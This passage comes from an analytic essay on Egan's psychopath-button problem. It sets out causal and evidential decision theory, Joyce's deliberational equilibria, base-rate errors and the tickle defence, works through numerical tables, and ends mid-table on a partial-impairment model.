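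Nearly all of that 95% comes from people who don't press. In terms of Paul's act credence p, the material conditional has a probability of

1 − p(1 − q).

When p is small, the result is close to 1 whatever q is. Here p is 5.85%, so *any* sentence of the form "either I don't press or …" is at least 94% probable. "Either I don't press or I'm not a psychopath" is false of only 90 people, so it is 99.1% probable. Paul could then be even more confident that "if I press, I'm not a psychopath" than that "if I press, I'm a psychopath".

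The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an everyday example of the same split. Someone is 90% certain that Sue won't get a job offer, and thinks there is a 10% chance that she would decline one. The material conditional "either Sue gets no offer or she declines it" is 91% probable. But it would be absurd for this person to be 91% confident that Sue will decline the job if she gets it.

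The philosopher H. P. Grice defended the material conditional by distinguishing what is true from what is helpful to say. In Lewis's example, a man points to some wholesome mushrooms and tells a friend, "You won't eat those and live." The remark is true because the friend leaves them alone, but it is misleading. Paul could say "I won't press and turn out not to be a psychopath" on equally poor grounds, because he expects not to press. The entry replies to Grice that the problem affects what people believe as well as what they say. Someone who thinks the mushrooms are safe, and that her friend won't eat them, doesn't believe that he will die if he eats them.

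Frank Jackson, another defender of the material conditional, added the rule that a speaker may assert it only if their confidence in it is robust. In Jackson's early work, this meant that the confidence would survive learning that the first part was true. Paul's 95% isn't robust in the population of 10,000. If he learned that he was going to press, he could rule out "I don't press", and his confidence would fall to 15%. So Jackson disagrees with Adams about what makes the sentence true, but both would have Paul assert it only if q is high.

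### Confidence in a rule without exceptions

Paul might instead be confident in a general rule that only psychopaths ever press. Suppose he gives the rule a 90% chance. If it is true, a presser is certainly a psychopath. But q can still be below 90%, because pressing would be evidence against the rule, just as it was against his belief that only 0.1% of ordinary people would press.

Suppose half of ordinary people would press if the rule were false. We keep π at 1% and a at 90%, and assume that Paul's type is no evidence about whether the rule holds. We can picture his uncertainty as ten equally likely populations of 10,000 people, with the rule true in nine of them.

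| | Psychopaths who press | Others who press | All pressers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine populations where the rule is true | 810 | 0 | 810 |
| One population where it is false | 90 | 4,950 | 5,040 |
| Total | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |

Only 810 of the 5,850 pressers live where the rule is true, so if Paul presses, his confidence in the rule should fall from 90% to 14%. The pressers include 900 psychopaths, so q is 15%.

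The 50% figure is a harsh assumption, because a rule that Paul believes has no exceptions may have only a few. If 1% of ordinary people would press when the rule is false, his confidence in the rule falls only to 81%, and q is 90%. The result therefore depends on how badly wrong he could be. At 50%, he would have to be 98.2% sure of the rule for q to reach one half, and 99.8% sure for it to reach 90%.

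EDT's advice is less sensitive. With the usual payoffs and the 50% figure, Paul should refrain as long as he is more than about 65% sure of the rule, because q then stays above the break-even probability of 5%.

### The calculation that turns 0.2% into 2%

The LessWrong participant who moved from a prior of 0.2% to a posterior of around 2% took Paul to be 90% confident. That update makes sense if 90% is the accuracy of pressing as a test for psychopathy, so that 90% of psychopaths press and 90% of other people refrain. The likelihood ratio is then 90%/10% = 9, which turns prior odds of 1 to 499 into 9 to 499, a probability of 1.8%.

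But Egan attaches Paul's confidence to the claim that only a psychopath would press. If the 90% is the chance that a presser is a psychopath, it is already the posterior, and there is nothing left to calculate. Consider a million people, of whom 2,000 are psychopaths. If 1,800 of the psychopaths press and 200 of the other 998,000 people do, q is 1,800/2,000, or 90%. The rarity of psychopaths is already part of that figure. To overcome it, the likelihood ratio has to be about 4,491, since

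1/499 × 4,491 = 9,

and odds of 9 to 1 are a probability of 90%. Someone who takes those final odds of 9 to 1, treats them as a likelihood ratio and multiplies by the prior odds of 1 to 499 has counted the base rate twice.

The participant could also reach this answer from 90% confidence in a rule without exceptions, but only on an extreme assumption. If 90% of psychopaths press, a likelihood ratio of 9 requires an average press rate of 10% among other people. A man who is 90% sure that none of them would press gets that average only if he assumes that, if he is wrong, all of them would.

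The choice between the two interpretations makes a large difference to the expected value of pressing. With the participant's loss of 100 and gain of 1, it is about −1 if q is 2%, but if q is 90% it is

0.10 × 1 − 0.90 × 100 = −89.9.

In the first case, a gain of slightly more than 2 would make pressing worthwhile. In the second, the gain would have to exceed 900, nine times the loss from dying. Paul can rule that out because he very strongly prefers living among psychopaths to dying.

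## Why the prior moves while the agent deliberates

Suppose that Paul is right, and that 90% of people who press are psychopaths. CDT still values pressing by the prior π, and the calculations so far have kept π at 1% while Paul makes up his mind. But π must agree with his posteriors, q and r, and with his act credence p:

π = pq + (1 − p)r.

Solving for p gives

p = (π − r) / (q − r).

Since r can't be negative, p is at most π/q. CDT advises pressing only when π is below the break-even probability τ. With τ at 5% and q at 90%, CDT therefore advises Paul to press only while p, his probability of pressing, is below 5.6%, which means he must be at least 94% sure that he won't press.

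Schwarz points out that if pressing is the rational choice and Paul knows he is rational, then Paul knows he will press, so he can't also be confident that he isn't a psychopath. A follower of CDT could hold the beliefs in the story only by thinking himself irrational, and it isn't obvious what it would be ideally rational for someone with that belief to do. Schwarz compares him to a person who never makes a mistake in finding prime factors but falsely believes that he often does. It is unclear how sure that person should be of his latest answer.

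Most people have no firm view about which decision theory they follow, so they could hold Paul's beliefs without contradiction. They run into difficulty once they start to lean towards pressing the button.

Egan knew that his cases limit the act credence. In the story of Mary, who wants to shoot Alfred, her credence that she would hit if she shot has to be above 0.5, and her credence that she would hit, given that she does shoot, has to be below 0.5. A note in his 2005 draft adds that her credence that she will shoot must be below 0.5 as well. That is slightly too strict. Write h for her credence that she hits given that she shoots, and g for her credence, given that she refrains, that she would have hit. Her overall credence that she would hit is ph + (1 − p)g. It is highest when g is 1, and then it equals 1 − p(1 − h). For this to exceed 0.5,

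p < 0.5 / (1 − h).

The limit is 0.5 only if Mary is certain to miss when she shoots. If h is 0.2, the limit is 0.625. A Mary who is 60% sure that she will shoot can then have an overall credence of 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52 that she would hit. But she can't be sure that she will shoot, because her overall credence in hitting would then fall to h, and under CDT she should not shoot.

### Joyce's murder lesion

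Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, adds numbers to Mary's story and uses them to defend CDT. A citizen has a gun aimed at the despot Alfred. She is a random member of a population in which 20% of people have a lesion that strengthens their nerve but makes their hands tremble. Of the people with the lesion, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Only 10% of the others shoot, and they always hit. Killing Alfred is worth 10, refraining is worth 0, and missing him is worth −30 because he would take revenge on the whole country.

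| | Shoot | Refrain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No lesion | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Among people who shoot, 16 in 24 have the lesion, so q is 66.7%. Among people who refrain, 4 in 76 have it, so r is 5.3% (Joyce prints 0.055). The agent starts with a credence of 24% that she will shoot. The table gives every number, so the story neither leaves out the base rate nor swaps two conditional probabilities.

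With the 20% prior, the value of shooting is

0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2,

which is more than 0, so CDT seems to advise shooting. With q in place of the prior, as in EDT, the value is −16.7. The break-even probability is 10/40, or 25%.

Joyce denies that a causal decision theorist should act on the figure of 2. He compares the citizen to a blackjack player who has a seven showing and hasn't looked at her other card. She puts her chance of holding at least 17 at 0.4, and on that basis she should ask for another card. But she loses nothing by looking, so it would be foolish to ask before she has looked. Joyce concludes that an agent should evaluate her options by her current beliefs, but should act on that evaluation only if those beliefs include all the freely available, relevant evidence about what her acts would cause.

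The citizen's own evaluation is evidence that she hasn't yet used. She regards herself as free to do what she thinks best, so finding that shooting is worth more than refraining should make her more confident that she will shoot. Shooting is a sign of the lesion, so she should also become more confident that she has it. That lowers the value of shooting, so she has to evaluate it again.

To describe the whole process, Joyce uses a model that the philosopher Brian Skyrms published in 1990. At each round the agent works out the value of every option, then raises the probability of those that are better than her current average and lowers the probability of those that are worse. One rule of this sort multiplies each option's probability by its value divided by the average value, on a scale where the worst outcome counts as 0. For the citizen, if shooting is currently worth x, the rule gives

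new p = p(x + 30) / (px + 30).

The table applies it with q and r fixed at 66.7% and 5.3%.

| Round | Probability of shooting (p) | Probability of the lesion | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0% | 20.0% | +2.00 |
| 1 | 25.2% | 20.7% | +1.71 |
| 2 | 26.3% | 21.4% | +1.45 |
| 10 | 30.8% | 24.2% | +0.34 |
| 20 | 31.9% | 24.9% | +0.05 |
| Limit | 32.1% | 25.0% | 0 |

If she started above 25%, shooting would have negative expected value, and the same rule would bring her down to that limit. At 25% the two options are equally good, so evaluating them again gives her no new information and she stops. Joyce calls this state the equilibrium and holds that she can act on her evaluation only there. CDT therefore makes her indifferent between the two options, whereas Egan says it singles out shooting.

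The argument requires her evaluation to be evidence about the lesion. It isn't in a case Joyce describes, where a chance device in her brain switches the lesion on with a probability of 20% at the moment of choice. This probability stays the same however inclined she is to shoot, and CDT recommends shooting. That seems right, because her position is the same as if she had no lesion and a gun that misfired one time in five.

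Causal decision theorists had long written as if only the initial probabilities mattered, and Joyce blames the examples they used. Suppose a shot that missed would chasten Alfred a little and was worth +1. If P is the probability of the lesion, shooting has an expected value of 10 − 9P, which is positive for any P. Susan's decision about smoking has the same structure, so updating her probability of having the condition doesn't affect CDT's advice, whereas updating does affect it for Mary and Paul.

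### Running together P(lesion) and P(lesion | shoot)

Many readers think the citizen clearly should refrain. Joyce suggests that they find the 20% too low, partly because people tend "to run together" their chance of having the lesion with their chance of having it given that they shoot, and have no clear idea whether they will shoot.

Joyce's readers make a different mistake from inverse confusion, which puts a in place of q. They put q in place of π. For the citizen, that raises the probability of the lesion from 20% to 66.7% and lowers the value of shooting from +2 to −16.7. An evidential decision theorist would object to calling this an error, since EDT uses q. Joyce can call it one because the citizen hasn't decided to shoot. Until she does, 20% is wrong because it ignores her evaluation, and 66.7% is wrong because it assumes the result of that evaluation.

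Joyce cites no experiment in which people made this mistake, so his suggestion is a conjecture about why readers react as they do. He also conjectures that people treat refraining as the status quo and are too cautious about leaving it. To support this, he changes the story so that Alfred is on his way to murder ten innocent people. Refraining now has a value of −10, a hit 0, and a miss −40. The differences between the outcomes are the same as before, but Joyce reports that some people are less comfortable holding fire. If so, part of the original intuition comes from how the story describes the options, not from the probability of the lesion.

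### Which conditional probability stays fixed

The table of rounds kept q and r constant while the prior rose. Earlier tables that varied the prior kept the press rates a and b constant instead, so q rose with π. Both methods are correct, but they suit different kinds of evidence.

Suppose the citizen notices that she judges shooting to be the better option, and that this bears on the lesion only by making her more likely to shoot. If she already knew that she would shoot, she would learn nothing more about the lesion from this judgment, so her q and r should stay the same. Now suppose that a doctor finds the lesion in her brother, and that it runs in families. This makes her more likely to have it, and raises her expectation of shooting only for that reason. People with the lesion still shoot 80% of the time and others 10%, so she should keep those rates and recalculate q.

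Joyce describes both patterns, along with others in which neither pair stays fixed, and says that for his purposes it doesn't matter which is right. The probability of the lesion at equilibrium is 25% in any case, since that is where shooting and refraining are equally good. But the other quantities do depend on it. With the press rates fixed,

p = 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% = 27.5%,

and q is 20/27.5, or 73%. The next table compares this with Paul's case, using the population of 10,000 in which 90% of psychopaths and 5% of other people press. Paul's equilibrium is at a prior of 5%.

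| Case | Held fixed | Act credence at equilibrium (p) | Posterior at equilibrium (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder lesion | q and r | 32.1% | 66.7% |
| Murder lesion | a and b | 27.5% | 72.7% |
| Paul | q and r | 32.0% | 15.4% |
| Paul | a and b | 9.3% | 48.6% |

If Paul takes his 1% prior from the population, the chance that he is a psychopath given that he presses is 15%. If he then learns something about his own mind that raises his prior to 5%, that chance rises to nearly half, so he can't keep using the 15% figure.

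People learn mostly about what they are going to do when they deliberate, which favours holding q and r fixed. Joyce gives a further reason in a note, using the version in which shooting is better whether or not the citizen has the lesion. A free agent who sees this should end up certain that she will shoot. If the press rates were fixed, her probability of shooting could never exceed 80%, so she would have to know that shooting was best while thinking it at least 20% likely that she wouldn't do it.

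### Acting from the equilibrium

According to Joyce, the citizen at equilibrium may shoot, refrain, or toss a coin of any bias and let it decide. Many people will think this still permits too much. It also means that whether she decides to shoot or refrain, she will wish she had chosen the other. If she decides to shoot, her probability of having the lesion rises to 66.7%, and shooting is worth −16.7. If she decides to refrain, the probability falls to 5.3%, and shooting would have been worth +7.9.

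Philosophers call an act ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent has decided on it, and some hold that only ratifiable acts are rational. Neither of the citizen's options is ratifiable, so by that standard she can't choose rationally. Joyce takes this as a reason to reject the standard. The citizen can foresee regretting either choice, but the regret would come from evidence she gets only by deciding, and she can't have that evidence for both options at once.

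The philosopher Frank Arntzenius thinks rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions, and he proposes mixed decisions to avoid this. In a mixed decision, the agent settles on a probability of shooting rather than deciding to shoot or refrain. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) objects to how Arntzenius calculates the value of such a decision. In his example, two pet brothers, Tom and Tim, are equally likely to be both cats or both dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a $100 bet that he is a dog. But suppose you bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. You will lose every time, although each bet was fair on its own. Averaging the values of the two bets is misleading because Tom's species both determines which bet you make and indicates whether it will win.

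The same arithmetic applies to the citizen. Suppose that 1,000 people reach her equilibrium and 321 of them shoot. If the shooters were picked at random, a quarter of them would have the lesion, so about 80 would miss and 241 would hit, and the losses and gains would cancel out. If the shooters select themselves and q is still two thirds, 214 miss and 107 hit. The whole group then loses about 5.4 per person, whereas it would lose nothing if everyone refrained.

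A causal decision theorist can reply that this average includes a correlation that no shooter brings about, and that CDT ignores such correlations when it advises Susan to smoke. But citizens who have the lesion avoid a disaster by refraining, whereas Susan's neighbours don't avoid any cancer by abstaining. Plommer tentatively favours Joyce's proposal, which leads to a similar process of deliberation for a different reason. The agent is taking in evidence, and the mixture doesn't need to be a further option with its own value.

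Schwarz reaches a similar result for Paul with his own payoffs, which put the break-even probability of psychopathy at 10%. Paul should be 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press. His credence that he will press and his credence that he is a psychopath are both 10% only because Schwarz assumes that all pressers are psychopaths and that people who refrain are not. If q were 90% instead, with r still 0, Paul would be 11% inclined to press. In the population of 10,000, where q is 15%, he would be 65% inclined to press, because the weaker the evidence from pressing, the more inclined to press he must be before the probability that he is a psychopath reaches 10%. Schwarz holds that in such cases CDT recommends a state of mind rather than an act. In nearly all real decisions that state is a settled intention to do one thing, so the distinction makes no practical difference.

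Ahmed objects that Paul can't be 90% confident of what he will do if he is indifferent between his options, unless he has given up his agency and is merely predicting himself. Schwarz answers that a donkey with two equally good stacks of hay can resolve to eat from one and then be confident that it will, without preferring that stack. The comparison is imperfect because resolving on one stack doesn't make the other look better, whereas resolving not to press makes pressing look better, so Paul's 90% confidence can't come from a resolution. Schwarz also suggests that a process below conscious reasoning might settle what Paul does, while Paul controls only how strongly he is inclined each way. This avoids the problem, but Schwarz accepts that it involves some loss of agency.

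Another defence of CDT doesn't rely on equilibria. Bales argues that people choose between intentions, so Egan's objection fails. Paul can drop the intention to press, as Lil can in the android case. He then avoids death, but this doesn't settle when he should stop deliberating. Once he has dropped the intention, he has evidence that he isn't a psychopath, and pressing looks attractive again.

### The two buttons with a moving prior

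If the prior moves, the two-button argument in *Push the Button* needs to be re-examined. Ahmed repeats it in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, the book Schwarz is commenting on. In the book, button A is free and button B has a fee. A is better than B and B is better than doing nothing, so Ahmed concludes that A is better than doing nothing.

A numerical example helps explain why Schwarz rejects the conclusion. With a fee of one unit, B is worth −91 if Paul is a psychopath and +9 if he isn't. Suppose Paul starts with a 1% prior that he is a psychopath.

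| Paul's options | His probability of being a psychopath | Values |
|---|---|---|
| B or nothing | 1% | B is worth +8, nothing 0 |
| A or B | near 100% | A is worth −90, B −91 |
| A or nothing | 10% | A and nothing are both worth 0 |

In the middle row, Paul knows he follows CDT and will therefore press A, which he believes only a psychopath would do. He expects to die whichever button he presses, and still prefers to save the fee. Schwarz finds the case peculiar because the psychopaths die either way. Pressing A can be a sign of psychopathy only if psychopaths are unusually likely to be causal decision theorists.

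Transitivity, the rule that lets Ahmed chain the two preferences together, applies to a single set of beliefs, but Paul's beliefs are different in each row. Ahmed asks what happens if all three options are open at once, which would fix a single set of beliefs. Schwarz answers that Paul should be 90% inclined to do nothing and 10% inclined to press A. At a 10% probability of psychopathy, A and doing nothing are both worth 0, and B is worth −1. This ranking is consistent, but it has an unwelcome consequence. Button B was worth pressing when it was the only button, and it stops being worth pressing when someone installs a second button that Paul has no preference for using. Schwarz has to say that the second button changes what Paul can believe about himself, which is true on Schwarz's assumptions.

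### Whether Egan compares two different situations

The coherence equation also raises a question about Egan's argument. CDT favours pressing when Paul is probably not a psychopath (π is 1% and p is at most 1.1%). Readers condemn pressing by imagining that he has pressed and therefore probably is one (p is close to 1 and π is close to 90%). Paul can't have both sets of beliefs at the same moment. If he has the second set, pressing is worth 5 − 90 = −85 under CDT too, so CDT also recommends not pressing. On this view, CDT doesn't give the wrong advice under any single description of the case.

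Egan has a good reply to the charge of switching descriptions. A prior of 1%, a posterior of 90% and an act credence of 1% are consistent, and a man who holds all three already knows, without imagining that he has pressed, that pressing would probably kill him. If CDT is a rule for acting on current beliefs, then under CDT he should press. The charge succeeds only with an extra premise, such as Joyce's requirement that an agent use all freely available evidence before acting. With that premise, the charge adds little to what Joyce had already argued.

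Some causal decision theorists accept that CDT advises pressing and defend the advice. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if well-known cases like Susan's smoking lesion don't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. Anyone who tells Susan to smoke already believes that an act can be rational even if it is bad news about something she can't change, and Paul can't change whether he is a psychopath. Without that belief, the case against pressing would depend almost entirely on readers' intuition, and a theorist who has learned to distrust any intuition that Susan should abstain can distrust this one too.

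This defence works only if π is low when Paul presses, and it is hard to see how it could be. By the time his hand is on the button, he expects to press, so p is close to 1 and π has risen to nearly q. Schwarz allows that we could perhaps imagine an agent who has no access to his own deliberation and learns what he has chosen only by watching himself do it. That agent's prior could stay at 1% until the end. But ordinary people aren't like that, and a causal decision theorist who defends pressing for them has to explain why they should act on a probability they no longer hold.

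### Risk aversion

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, thinks that part of the intuition against pressing has another source, which is a dislike of risk. In his version Paul loses 1,000 if he presses as a psychopath and gains 100 if he presses as a non-psychopath. Paul's probability of being a psychopath starts at 5%, q is 90%, and r is 5%. The ordinary CDT value of pressing is

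0.05 × (−1,000) + 0.95 × 100 = +45.

Solomon then applies a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows for caution. It starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a reduced version of its probability. If Paul squares the probability, pressing is worth

−1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95² = −7.25,

so a risk-averse causal decision theorist refrains. Solomon doesn't say whether such caution is rational. If it is, CDT can adopt it and agree with Egan's readers about Paul. If it isn't, the readers' intuition may be one more case of a familiar irrationality.

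Deliberation strengthens the result. Without risk aversion, Paul reaches equilibrium when he is 9.1% likely to be a psychopath and about 5% likely to press. With risk aversion, pressing is worthwhile only if the probability that he is a psychopath falls below 4.7%. That probability can't fall below r, which is 5%, so Paul becomes certain that he won't press. Refraining is now ratifiable, because this certainty gives him no reason to reconsider.

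The result depends mostly on the 5% value of r. Solomon introduces it by assuming that Paul is quite confident that all psychopaths would press, "so" the probability of psychopathy given refraining is 0.05. But the press rate a describes what psychopaths would do, while r also depends on how many people refrain. Suppose there are 10,000 people, 500 of them psychopaths, and 95% of the psychopaths press. Then 475 psychopaths press and 25 refrain. With q at 90%, about 528 people press and 9,472 refrain, so r is 25/9,472, or 0.26%. Inferring that 5% of refrainers are psychopaths because 5% of psychopaths refrain would be inverse confusion again, this time about the people who refrain, whom other discussions ignore.

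An author may stipulate r directly, but Solomon's starting point is still a problem. If the prior and r are both 5%, p must be exactly 0, so Paul is certain from the outset that he won't press. If r is 0.26% instead, pressing is worth about +94 to a Paul who has decided to refrain, even if he is risk-averse, so his choice is unstable again. At equilibrium, his credence that he will press is about 5%, compared with 10% for a risk-neutral Paul. Risk aversion could still make refraining stable if dying were bad enough, but the loss would have to be roughly 190 times the gain. For smaller losses, it makes pressing less likely but leaves the choice unstable.

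### Whether deliberators have act credences

Every argument in this section for a moving prior uses p, Paul's probability for his own act. The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that people should have such probabilities while they deliberate. If he is right, there is no p to put into the equation for π, and neither Joyce's rounds of evaluation nor Schwarz's state of indecision can begin.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses a bet to argue against assigning probabilities to one's own options while deliberating. Suppose a woman can choose a or b, and prefers a. Someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she chooses a. She can guarantee herself the $10 by taking the bet and choosing a, so she should be willing to pay up to $10 for the bet. If her probability for an event is the rate at which she will bet on it, she must be certain that she will choose a. But then b is no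 longer a serious possibility for her, and she has nothing to deliberate about. The same would hold in every decision, so the options a person could choose would always be exactly the rational ones, and a theory of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi allows that a deliberator could have such probabilities, but he calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" because they play no part in working out what to do.

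Levi is answering Wlodek Rabinowicz, who had replied that a person may be ready to take the bet and perform *a* together without being ready to take the bet by itself. If she has any doubt that she would go through with *a*, she could lose money on the bet. Levi responds that the scenario leaves no room for doubt, because taking the bet and doing *a* is one of the options under her control. On his view, a person who can only accept or refuse the bet, and must then wait to see what she does, isn't deliberating.

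She can be uncertain about what she will choose even though Levi is right that the bet can't measure her uncertainty, since taking it gives her a new reason to choose a. A smoker who is trying to quit may wonder how likely she is to smoke tonight. If a friend then offers her $1,000 not to, she may become sure that she won't, but she really was uncertain before the offer.

The claim that act credences are useless is also much less plausible for Paul than for the woman choosing between a and b, because Paul's probability of pressing is evidence about whether he is a psychopath, and so about whether the button would kill him, whereas her probability of choosing a is no evidence about what a would bring. Joyce makes the general point that under CDT, agents should ignore what their acts indicate about things they can't influence, but must use any information about what their acts would cause,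 including information about what they are inclined to do.

A follower of Levi could still refuse to give Paul an act credence. The coherence equation would then not apply to Egan's example, and Paul could have a prior of 1% and a posterior of 90% without believing anything about how likely he is to press. But the follower of Levi would need another way to explain what happens to the 1% as Paul finds himself reaching for the button. If it stays at 1%, Paul is ignoring the best evidence he has about the danger, and if it rises, he is treating his own inclination as a sign of what he will do.

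## Whether the statistic applies to a person who reasons about it

In the population of 10,000, 15% of those who press the button are psychopaths. That figure covers everyone who presses, for whatever reason, but Paul would press only after concluding that he should. If people who reason their way to pressing are more or less likely to be psychopaths than other pressers, the 15% figure can be wrong for him even though it is right for the population. How much they differ depends on why psychopaths press so often. Psychopathy may make people want to press or interfere with their reasoning, or pressing may be part of what makes someone a psychopath.

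### Desires that Paul can notice

Suppose psychopaths press the button only because they strongly want to, and anyone else who wants to as strongly is just as likely to press it. In the next table, all 100 psychopaths and 550 of the other people have this desire, and 90% of those who have it press the button.

| | Press | Refrain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths, all with the desire | 90 | 10 | 100 |
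| Others with the desire | 495 | 55 | 550 |
| Others without it | 0 | 9,350 | 9,350 |

The press rates are the same as before, so q is still 90/585, or 15%. But Paul can notice his desire before he decides. Of the 650 people who have it, 100 are psychopaths, which is also 15%. Of the 65 who have it and refrain, 10 are psychopaths, and that is 15% again. Once Paul knows that he has the desire, his choice tells him nothing more about his type. Writing D for the desire,

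P(T | press, D) = P(T | D) = P(T | refrain, D).

Philosophers say that the desire screens off the type from the choice. Among people with the desire, psychopaths and others press the button at the same rate, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and, by the odds form of Bayes' rule, pressing does not change the odds that such a person is a psychopath.

In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells used screening off to defend EDT, an argument that became known as the tickle defence. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, traces the name to a thought experiment in which an agent feels a tickle in a little finger exactly when some hidden fact is true. Susan's craving for cigarettes could work like the tickle. If her condition makes people smoke only by making them crave cigarettes, her craving is already evidence that she has it, and whether she smokes adds no further evidence. Under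 EDT she should then smoke, as under CDT.

The same defence makes refraining the better choice for Paul under both theories. His desire makes him 15% likely to be a psychopath, and the break-even probability is 5%, so pressing is worth about −10 under both. The earlier CDT value of +4 relied on the 1% prior, which Paul should have given up when he noticed what he wanted. Unlike Susan, who would rather smoke whether or not she has the condition, Paul has to consider how likely he is to be a psychopath even when his choice can't affect that probability. If 4,950 of the non-psychopaths also had the desire, only 2% of the people with it would be psychopaths, and pressing would be the better choice under both theories.

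The desire to press does not screen off the choice from psychopathy if psychopaths act on that desire at a different rate from other people who have it. For example, everyone might want to press, and psychopaths might lack the restraint that stops most other people. Paul would then learn nothing from his desire, but pressing would still raise his probability of being a psychopath from 1% to 15%.

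Paul may also misjudge what he wants. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) avoids using Susan's case against EDT partly because the case requires an agent who is uncertain about her own desires. Suppose that, whatever their type, 80% of people with the desire to press recognise it, and 10% of people without it mistakenly think they have it. Paul's probability of being a psychopath is then as follows.

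| What Paul believes about himself | Before choosing | If he presses | If he refrains |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has the desire | 5.5% | 15.4% | 0.8% |
| He does not have it | 0.2% | 15.4% | 0.02% |

Pressing is still evidence in both rows, because in this population only people who really have the desire press. In the top row the theories agree, since 5.5% is already above the break-even probability. In the bottom row they disagree more sharply than before. For a man who sees no such desire in himself, pressing is worth +4.8 under CDT, but if he presses, he has the same 15% chance of being a psychopath as any other presser.

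### Knowing all of one's beliefs and desires

Eells based his argument on a metatickle, a proposition that describes all the agent's beliefs and desires, rather than on a single feeling. He assumed that a hidden cause can make a rational person choose an act only by giving them beliefs and desires that make the act look best. Someone who knows all their own beliefs and desires would then know everything through which the cause could affect their choice. Eells also assumed that the cause would not change the person's decision rule, because other influences on their rationality, such as training, would outweigh the cause.

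*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) quotes an objection from David Lewis. Lewis accepted the defence for fully rational agents, if rationality includes self-knowledge, but thought a decision theory should also advise partly rational people. Something besides their beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are before they act. Huttegger answers that the aim is to compare the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT is demanding too, because agents must weigh every relevant causal hypothesis. He adds, following Robert Stalnaker, that people can have access to their own beliefs without being able to put them into words. Comparing the best versions of the theories is fair, but it doesn't help a Paul who is in the bottom row of the table and doesn't know it.

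The defence also needs an account of how an agent acquires this knowledge. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, held that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation. Brian Skyrms showed that an evidential deliberator might never reach that end. Huttegger sets out the argument for a different puzzle, but it also applies to Susan. Suppose smoking is worth +1 to her and cancer −100. Under EDT she prefers to abstain as long as her probability of cancer is more than one percentage point higher if she smokes than if she abstains. Skyrms assumed that this gap shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of what she will do. While she is undecided the gap is wide, so she moves towards abstaining. As she grows surer that she will abstain, the gap narrows to one percentage point, where the two options are equally good. She stops there, almost certain that she will abstain but,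 in Skyrms's phrase, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

Huttegger drops the assumption that only certainty about the choice can close the gap. In his model, Susan keeps learning about her own attitudes even when the options look equally good, so the gap continues to narrow and she ends up smoking. He restricts the result to agents who act "with integrity", meaning their choice depends only on their credences, values and a decision rule they accept. An agent who suspects a hidden influence on her choices can't expect deliberation to remove the correlation.

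Making q and r equal doesn't determine what value they share. Any value will do for Susan, but Khan shows that the value matters in unstable problems, where each option looks worse as the agent becomes surer of choosing it. In one such problem, Tereza hears that Death will come for her tomorrow in whichever of two cities he has predicted she will be. She can stay in Damascus or pay one unit to flee to Aleppo, and surviving is worth ten. Khan considers a version of Huttegger's model in which the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that she stays and the probability that he is there given that she flees move towards each other at the same speed and meet at their average. She ends up certain to stay if the two probabilities initially add up to more than 0.9, and certain to flee if they add up to less. Under Joyce's method, she instead flees with probability 0.474, and Huttegger's model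 gives that answer only if deliberation follows a very particular path.

Khan counts the psychopath button among the problems with a similar structure. Paul's payoffs differ slightly from Tereza's, because refraining is worth 0 to him whatever his type, but the value at which q and r meet matters to him too. Suppose q starts at 90% and r near 0. If they meet at their average, 45%, Paul ends up certain that he won't press, yet thinks it almost as likely as not that he is a psychopath. If q starts at 9%, they meet at 4.5%, which is below the break-even probability, and he ends up certain that he will press. If they meet at his 1% prior rather than at their average, he presses in both cases. Paul therefore needs to know what his beliefs and desires indicate about his type, and he can't learn that by reflecting on the decision.

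### If psychopathy interferes with reasoning

One participant in the LessWrong thread about Paul asks what mechanism connects psychopathy with pressing. The participant argues that the problem is ill-defined if psychopathy affects the ability to reason, because Paul is supposed to reason his way to a choice and may be unable to. If the mechanism is something else, pressing "because of the outcome of a reasoning process" isn't correlated with psychopathy, even though pressing in general is.

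Someone else in the thread replies that the question is for the reader, who can reason even if Paul can't. Given Paul's values, either pressing or not pressing should be better for him, whether or not he can choose. The first participant doubts that an act can be better for someone who can't perform it. The other answers that Paul might press by accident. The first participant points out that we then need to know whether "only a psychopath would press" covers accidents. If it doesn't, pressing by accident may be safe for Paul when pressing deliberately is not.

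The reply about the reader seems right as far as it goes, since we can say that a drunk man ought not to drive even if he is too drunk to work that out. The second half of the original answer is less certain, because psychopathy could give Paul the values he reasons from. Pressing the button because of an argument would then still be evidence of psychopathy.

Impaired reasoning makes the case ill-defined only if the impairment is total. Soares and Levinstein give a precise model of partial impairment for the story of Mary and Alfred, and say it would also work for the button. In their model, some people's wiring determines what they do, and the lesion affects which wiring they have. Everyone else does whatever their decision theory recommends. To apply this to the population of 10,000, suppose that half of the psychopaths and half of the non-psychopaths act automatically. Among those who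 act automatically, 90% of the psychopaths and 10% of the non-psychopaths press the button.

| | Psychopaths | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Press automatically | 45 | 495 |
| Refrain automatically | 5 | 4,455 |
| Follow the argument | 50 | 4,950 |

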